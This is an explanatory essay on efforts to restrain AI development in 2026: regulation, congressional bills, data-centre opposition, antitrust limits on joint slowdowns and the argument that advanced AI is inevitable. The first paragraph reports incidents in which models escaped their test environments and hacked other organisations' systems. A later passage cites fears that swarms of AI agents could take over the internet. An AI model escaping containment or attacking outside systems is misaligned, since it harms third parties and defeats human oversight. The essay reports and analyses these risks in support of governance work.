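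The EU's power over general-purpose models is separate from the Act's ban on most live facial recognition by police. It covers what companies sell in Europe, and a developer could respond by selling elsewhere. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing before release, The Next Web reported in October 2026. That would be a serious gap, because some of the year's worst incidents happened during tests, when models got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. By December the Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over such incidents, according to Reuters.

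The fines in the New York law won't be much of a restraint on their own. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's maximum fine would be around $2 billion for a company with revenue at that rate. The state laws may still affect companies' decisions indirectly. A company that has published a promise not to release a certain kind of model will find it harder to release one quietly, and incident reports give regulators and courts information they can act on.

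#### Bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, American companies already face an informal licensing system, which officials can tighten or drop without a vote.

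The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models act in unintended ways and harm outsiders. It comes closest to restraining development, since it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, a long time at the current pace of AI development. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

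None of these proposals is law. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared a committee over the summer, but none of those had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If bills lapse in January, their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

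Members of Congress have quickly changed what they are willing to propose, however. A June draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version of the FRONTIER Act that Obernolte introduced in July was also meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

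Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues that it would criminalise some of today's AI. In November Casar said that his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Either ban would restrain development directly, which no American AI law now does.

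### Residents have stopped some data centres

Companies train and run capable AI in large data centres, which local governments can refuse to allow. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows the opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, including about $18 billion blocked outright. The news outlet Heatmap later counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, roughly four times as many as in 2024. Together they would have needed at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity, compared with the roughly 20 gigawatts that all American data centres drew on average in 2023.

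These counts probably overstate how much computing power AI companies lost. Developers often propose more sites than they expect to build, and they can take a rejected project elsewhere. In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted unanimously not to annex the site of Project Blue, a huge development that would have used city water. The developer then switched to a cooling system that needs far less water and continued the project outside the city limits.

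Some places have adopted moratoria instead of fighting one project at a time. In August 2025, St Charles, Missouri, halted new data centres for a year. Singapore stopped approving them in 2019, mainly because of the land and power they use, and started again in 2022 with stricter efficiency rules. During and after the pause, many companies built just across the border in Malaysia. The same displacement weakened city bans on face searches, but a data centre can serve its users from much further away.

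Most opponents of data centres worry about electricity bills, water and noise. They would often be satisfied if the building went up in another county, so they are not trying to hold back AI and usually don't. Refusals that spread to whole states or to grid connections could have a larger effect, because developers would have fewer places to build. Candidates of both parties campaigned in the 2026 midterms on utility bills that voters blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump backed more data centres when he presented the September accord.

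### Why companies find it hard to slow down together

Anthropic has said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is", as quoted in Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's September essay. Companies could avoid this by slowing down together, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, because customers then get less or pay more.

On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's renamed AI business). They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Courts usually want evidence of an actual agreement, and similar public statements may not be enough. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing dates or training plans with rivals,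 and a joint slowdown would require those discussions.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for talks about testing methods, but an agreement on how fast to improve models would be much riskier without a law to support it. Companies that slowed down because a statute required it would have a far better defence, so the antitrust problem exists largely because Congress has not acted.

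Agreement between countries is further off. The United States and China set up a hotline in September for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But soon afterwards Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The main international restraint is one that the United States imposes on its rival. Since October 2022 it has limited exports of advanced chips to China, at some cost to American chip companies. Amodei estimates that the best American models are in most cases no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but nobody knows how much of that lead comes from the chip controls.

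### How fast AI has kept moving

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. At that rate, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 35 hours in six weeks, which is how long Anthropic delayed its training run. If every developer had stopped for that long, the world would have forgone about eight hours of growth in the horizon.

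Only one developer delayed, and its rivals are very close in capability. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability on 9 November, beating the previous record of 169 and exceeding the earlier trend of about 14 points a year. Eight days later, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. So when one company holds back, a customer who wants the most capable model can switch to another.

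Spending has grown too. According to Fortune's report on its securities filing, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and the company had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Commitments of this size give AI the kind of momentum that Hughes described in electric power, because leaving computers idle is expensive for a company that has promised to pay for them for years.

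Investors may end up slowing AI more than any of the decisions above. Chip companies' shares lost a quarter of their value in October and November, partly because of doubts about whether AI spending will pay off. If funding became scarce, companies would train fewer large models to save money, which would not count as restraint.

The deliberate decisions have delayed particular models by between six weeks and nine months, and Fable 5's safeguards show that they can also change what the public gets. They have affected the whole field much less. By the only published estimate, the largest voluntary delay in training slowed the field by a few days. Use has hardly been restrained, with OpenAI alone reporting 1.2 billion weekly users in September. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government have all postponed or restricted a model, but none of them is publicly known to have permanently given up a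 more capable one that it knew how to build.

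## What do the surveillance cases imply for the claim that advanced AI is inevitable?

The surveillance cases count against the claim that everyone who could use a technology ends up using it, but they hardly touch the claim that somebody will build much stronger AI. People who call AI inevitable often mean both. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Capable AI gives its owner an advantage that nothing else matches.
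2. Some rival will therefore always pursue it.
3. No authority can stop all the rivals.
4. So somebody will build it, and people everywhere will deploy it.

In his January essay, Amodei used all three premises to argue that nobody can stop AI or slow it by much. Even if the premises are true, they show only that somebody will build the technology. To conclude that people everywhere will deploy it, one must also assume that those who don't use it will lose to those who do. Dafoe's account of competition supplies that assumption for armies and some companies, but fits schools, courts and town councils much less well.

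### Does AI give an advantage that nothing else matches?

None of the 17 surveillance cases clearly shows anyone forgoing a tool of proven high value for ten years without using a substitute. The cases therefore can't show that people would turn down AI if it is worth as much as its developers expect.

Developers expect advanced AI to be worth a great deal. Amodei wrote of trillions of dollars a year and called AI "such a glittering prize" that people find it very hard to restrain at all. In 2023 the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a Senate hearing that AI as capable as people would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach (2026) writes in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that this is more than 200 times the value of the American stock market, and that Russell did not explain the figure at the hearing.

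Russell's figure is a guess at what the whole world would gain. A race depends more on what one company or country would gain over the others, and how soon. For companies the gain is already large and quick, as Anthropic's revenue shows. For countries it is less certain, because general-purpose technologies take time to raise military strength, as Ding and Dafoe describe. AI may be different because it can speed up work on its own successors, so a lead of a few months could grow. Much of the disagreement over whether a company or country can wait without falling too far behind is about whether a lead would grow in this way.

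An owner also has to control a system to benefit from it. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Police departments that used license plate cameras did not face the risk that the cameras would attack someone else's computers. If governments came to think they would probably lose control of the next AI system, each would have less reason to build it.

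They might not see the danger in time, however. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects the temptation to be especially strong for AI that can automate AI research, because its dangers are less obvious than those of a system that could do great harm directly. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which wants governments to halt or strictly control the most powerful AI. He is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.)

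### Will some rival always pursue it?

Among companies, somebody usually has. When three large firms stepped back from police face matching, specialist suppliers carried on.

Many governments, though not all, have forgone nuclear weapons, but the inevitability argument requires only one determined rival to go ahead. City bans on face searches provide little evidence about this kind of rivalry between states.

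What a rival does also depends on what it expects others to do. The race to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which never built one, showed this. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that foreign governments might develop AI more and more recklessly to keep pace with the United States, and might even consider a preventive war. The paper examines how American officials could convince them that the United States would not use a decisive lead against them. A government that expects to catch up in ten years would only need those assurances to hold until then.

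The years just after 1945 offer a precedent for attempting restraint. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites work by Zaidi and Dafoe on this period, when the great powers seriously discussed avoiding a nuclear arms race and influential people considered giving up their country's monopoly. Those proposals failed, and the paper concludes that a new technology can briefly make ambitious agreements possible, though most come to nothing. It also reports Boudreaux's warning that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's lead.

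That warning is a problem for Amodei's plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments on safety, but he also wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports to China. Chinese officials could reasonably take this as a request to slow down while staying behind. Amodei would answer that without the controls, democracies would have no lead to give them time to work on safety. Both points seem right, which is partly why an agreement is difficult.

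On this evidence, some rival will probably keep pursuing stronger AI, but it is too strong to say that one always will. How hard rivals push depends partly on fear, which other governments can increase or reduce.

### Can any authority stop them all?

In the surveillance cases, an authority could usually enforce a rule against a company that had something to lose within the authority's reach. By that standard, the US government has plenty of power over American AI developers, as its June order to Anthropic showed. It has no such power over developers in China, but the Chinese government does. Together, the two governments could enforce rules against most of the leading developers.

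According to Peter Barnett, the two governments would have to forbid anyone to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, move large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and track new chips as they leave the factory. People could keep using existing models. Each government would also let the other check its compliance, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deeply distrusting each other.

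The plan is physically possible because training the best models takes so much equipment. Developers may use 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train one model. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. A handful of factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, and they depend on a few suppliers of memory and machinery.

These advantages are shrinking. Smugglers and ordinary buyers are spreading chips to more places, and researchers keep publishing ways to train one model across many small sites. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a developer needs 100,000 chips to train a model today, somebody could train an equally capable one in the same time with about 410 chips after five years at the slow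 rate, or with fewer than 30 after two years at the fast rate.

Governments that wanted to preserve the limit would therefore also have to restrict some research, and Barnett concedes that this would be hard to enforce. Few people can currently advance the field, which makes enforcement easier because a government would have trouble recruiting many of them for a secret project unnoticed. AI that does the research itself would remove that safeguard.

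So stopping them all is still physically possible today, but essentially no authority is trying, and the two governments that matter most have agreed on little more than a hotline. The premise that no authority can stop them all could still come true. Barnett thinks nobody will know in advance when the last chance has passed, so he recommends that governments start tracking chips now, even if they don't currently want to restrain anything.

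### Why AI may be harder to restrain than surveillance

A council can ban face searches because everyone knows roughly what a face search is, and police who lose face matching can still do nearly everything else they did before. Capable AI, however, is one product with thousands of uses. A government worried about cyberattacks would have to pick out the dangerous requests or give up the whole system, which its own staff may use to write letters and check software.

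A government also can't recall a model once other people have copied it. The best openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy can run it on a few chips, though training it took thousands. Even a developer that deleted a model would have trouble proving it, because training leaves copies on many machines. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. Britain, by contrast, could shred the disks that held its identity register, and few people had reason to suspect that someone had kept a copy.

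Partial restraint may also protect people much less from advanced AI than from surveillance. The Illinois law protects people in Illinois even if shops in Indiana scan every face. But people in a country that bans a dangerous AI system could still suffer if somebody abroad loses control of one. In September Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, a rule that nine out of ten developers obeyed might still fail to prevent such harm.

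This last difference applies only to some uses of AI. A school that doesn't let software mark essays protects its own pupils from bad marking, whatever other schools do. The same is true of a court that won't use AI to help set bail, or a hospital that insists on a human diagnosis. For decisions like these, the experience of Illinois and San Francisco carries over fairly well.

### Why it may be easier in some ways

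Many of the most capable models run only on computers that their developer controls or rents, so the developer can withdraw them everywhere at once. After the June order, no customer had to return anything, whereas workers in San Diego will have to take down the license plate cameras one by one. A developer loses this ability when it publishes a model for anyone to download, so the choice between selling access and giving away the files may matter more for later restraint than almost any other decision a company makes.

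Outsiders can also see more of what AI developers are building than of how police use face recognition. A detective can get round a ban on face searches with one email, and years may pass before anyone finds out. Nobody can hide a very large data centre from its neighbours or the electricity company, and governments could use that visibility to check compliance with an agreement.

Buyers can refuse AI, much as many cities refused Flock's cameras. A hospital or government department can decline an AI system or insist on conditions before signing. Refusing will probably become harder as staff come to depend on the system. Barnett lists this kind of dependence, along with AI companies' growing political power, among the developments that could make restraint politically impossible.

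### How the number of developers changes the odds

Suppose ten developers could each build a dangerous system, and each has a 90 per cent chance of refraining in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten refrain that year is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If only three developers could build it, the chance is about 73 per cent.

Restraint becomes much less likely over a longer period. If p is one developer's chance of refraining for a year, n the number of developers and t the number of years, the chance that nobody builds the system is p^(n×t). If p is 90 per cent, the chance over five years is about 21 per cent for three developers and half of one per cent for ten. The 90 per cent is an invented figure, and real developers differ from one another, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Restraint is likely to last longer with fewer developers, but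 if each of them keeps deciding separately, one will probably build the system eventually.

This arithmetic holds only if developers decide independently, and they don't have to. If all ten followed a single decision that had a 90 per cent chance of being to refrain, there would be a 90 per cent chance that nobody built the system. That chance would stay the same if ninety more developers followed the same decision.

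An enforceable rule would bring the real situation closer to that. Suppose such a rule has an 80 per cent chance of holding in a given year and stopping everyone, and that if it fails, the ten developers decide separately as before. The chance that nobody builds the system is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 87 per cent, compared with 35 per cent without the rule. If the rule failed, it would fail for all ten at once, so its enforcement would matter more than any one company's good intentions.

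A shared supplier can have a similar effect, because a developer without chips has to refrain. Leach cites research which found that nearly every AI start-up depends on Microsoft, Amazon or Google for computing power. But a supplier's refusal only works if developers can't buy elsewhere. Chip and cloud companies also make money by supplying developers, so they would probably refuse only if the law required it.

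The White House accord at least showed that the leading developers can meet with each other and with Nvidia, which supplies most of them with chips. According to Basu, President Trump called the document "morally binding". But it is a page long, mentions future laws only vaguely and sets no limit on what the companies may build, so it hardly changes these odds.

If each of the 17,000 American law enforcement agencies had a 90 per cent chance of going without some tool, at least one would almost certainly use it, but about 15,300 would not. One user is enough to show that a technology exists, but a claim that it has spread everywhere has to be true of nearly every potential user. An argument that somebody is bound to build stronger AI therefore can't show that every school and police force is bound to use it.

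### What this means for each of the four claims

The claim that advanced AI will exist is already true of today's capable AI. The surveillance cases offer little evidence about the much stronger systems that developers expect next, because bans on use rarely slowed development. The claim is probably right about those systems if things go on as they are, with no enforceable agreement between the United States and China. But it depends on that condition, which people who call the outcome inevitable tend to leave out.

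The strict claim that AI will spread to everyone fails, as it did for cameras and face searches, because some institutions will refuse particular uses and manage without them. The looser claim that most people and organisations will use some form of capable AI seems safe, since many people already do. The surveillance cases are most informative about individual uses. Some places will probably go without a particular use for many years if refusing it puts an institution at little disadvantage to its rivals and a law gives someone the power to enforce the refusal.

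The claim about form is the weakest of the four. Flock shortened its storage period, the EU's scanning law left out encrypted messages, and the public got Claude Fable 5 only with safeguards. In his November essay, Amodei rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how developers train and test their systems, and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. In *The inevitability fetish*, jodi7768, who is far more hostile to the industry, agrees on this one point, arguing that even if something is bound to come, we can't infer its form from that.

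The known delays to AI models have been much shorter than most of the surveillance restraints. How much a delay achieves also depends on when it comes. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that spending a year or two studying today's models would be worthwhile. Supporters of the 2023 letter could reply that a pause then would also have given governments time to write rules before so much money was at stake. On either view, people can choose when to slow down, and a law could impose a much longer delay than one company could manage alone.

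### Does believing that AI is inevitable help to make it so?

Leach studied six hearings on AI that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. She went through 15 hours of recorded testimony from 21 witnesses, many of them from technology companies, and grouped their statements into themes. One theme was that nobody can stop AI. William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of calls for a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers around.

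Leach concludes that industry witnesses spread this view and that it led senators to rule out slowing AI down. The hearings show that witnesses and senators spoke in similar terms, but not who influenced whom. For example, Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing, and Dally did not testify until the third. Blumenthal was also making a prediction about politics. It proved right, and might have done so whatever the witnesses told him.

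She also points out that industry witnesses contradicted themselves by describing AI as inevitable but also as so fragile that strict rules might stall it. The two claims can be consistent if the witnesses meant that somebody will build AI but American companies could lose their lead. In that case, though, their real concern was who builds it and when, and legislators can influence both.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how believing that advanced AI is inevitable could make it so. They trace the idea to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be first with superhuman machines because the winner would gain so much. They write that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

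Fisher and Severini distinguish a strong form of the belief that advanced AI is inevitable, which holds that the transformation is certain, from a weak form, which holds that it is likely. The strong form requires a good deal of faith, since nobody can prove that past trends will continue. Some of the doubts they collected now look mistaken, such as the idea that AI trained on human work could not do better than people. But their point about competition doesn't depend on those doubts, because even a developer who thinks success is only likely may decide to race.

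Belief in inevitability can also have an effect through money. According to jodi7768, AI executives have to talk about inevitability because they need investors to pay billions for a technology whose uses are still unclear. Without that money, they couldn't build the technology. Governments can face similar pressure. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites Bareis and Katzenbach's comparison of national AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four strategies presented AI as inevitable. Bareis and Katzenbach thought this created a "lock-in", because governments that had invested and made promises then needed results to justify them.

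*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds something similar in essays by Altman and Amodei. It argues that they present the decisions of particular firms and investors as the natural course of history. One of its examples is Altman's remark that the path to an "Intelligence Age" is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". Altman's wording is less fatalistic than the paper suggests, because people have to supply all three and could decide not to.

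Nobody has measured how strong any of these effects is. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. He found a wide range of attitudes, but claims of inevitable progress were common in the most enthusiastic ones. He chose not to make claims about how such talk affects society because that is so hard to establish. The surveillance cases include at least one clear counterexample. Milwaukee's police chief suspended facial recognition the day after calling it all but inevitable.

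Expecting powerful AI can also lead people to prepare for it. A government that thought such systems were impossible would have no reason to track chips or pay for inspectors. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that people who fear an AI catastrophe, people who want to speed AI up and critics of its present harms all treat AI's path as fixed. That seems wrong about at least some who fear catastrophe. MIRI, their example of that group, wants an international "off switch", and Peter Barnett, who works there, thinks the outcome depends on what governments do in the next few years.

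Amodei founded Anthropic partly because he believed that if careful people did not build AI, authoritarian powers would have it anyway. That expectation led him both to take precautions and to add another competitor to the race. The company has let outside evaluators work inside it and delayed its own training. It has also become one of the strongest competitors, and Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Nobody can say with confidence whether AI would be arriving sooner or later if he had stayed out.
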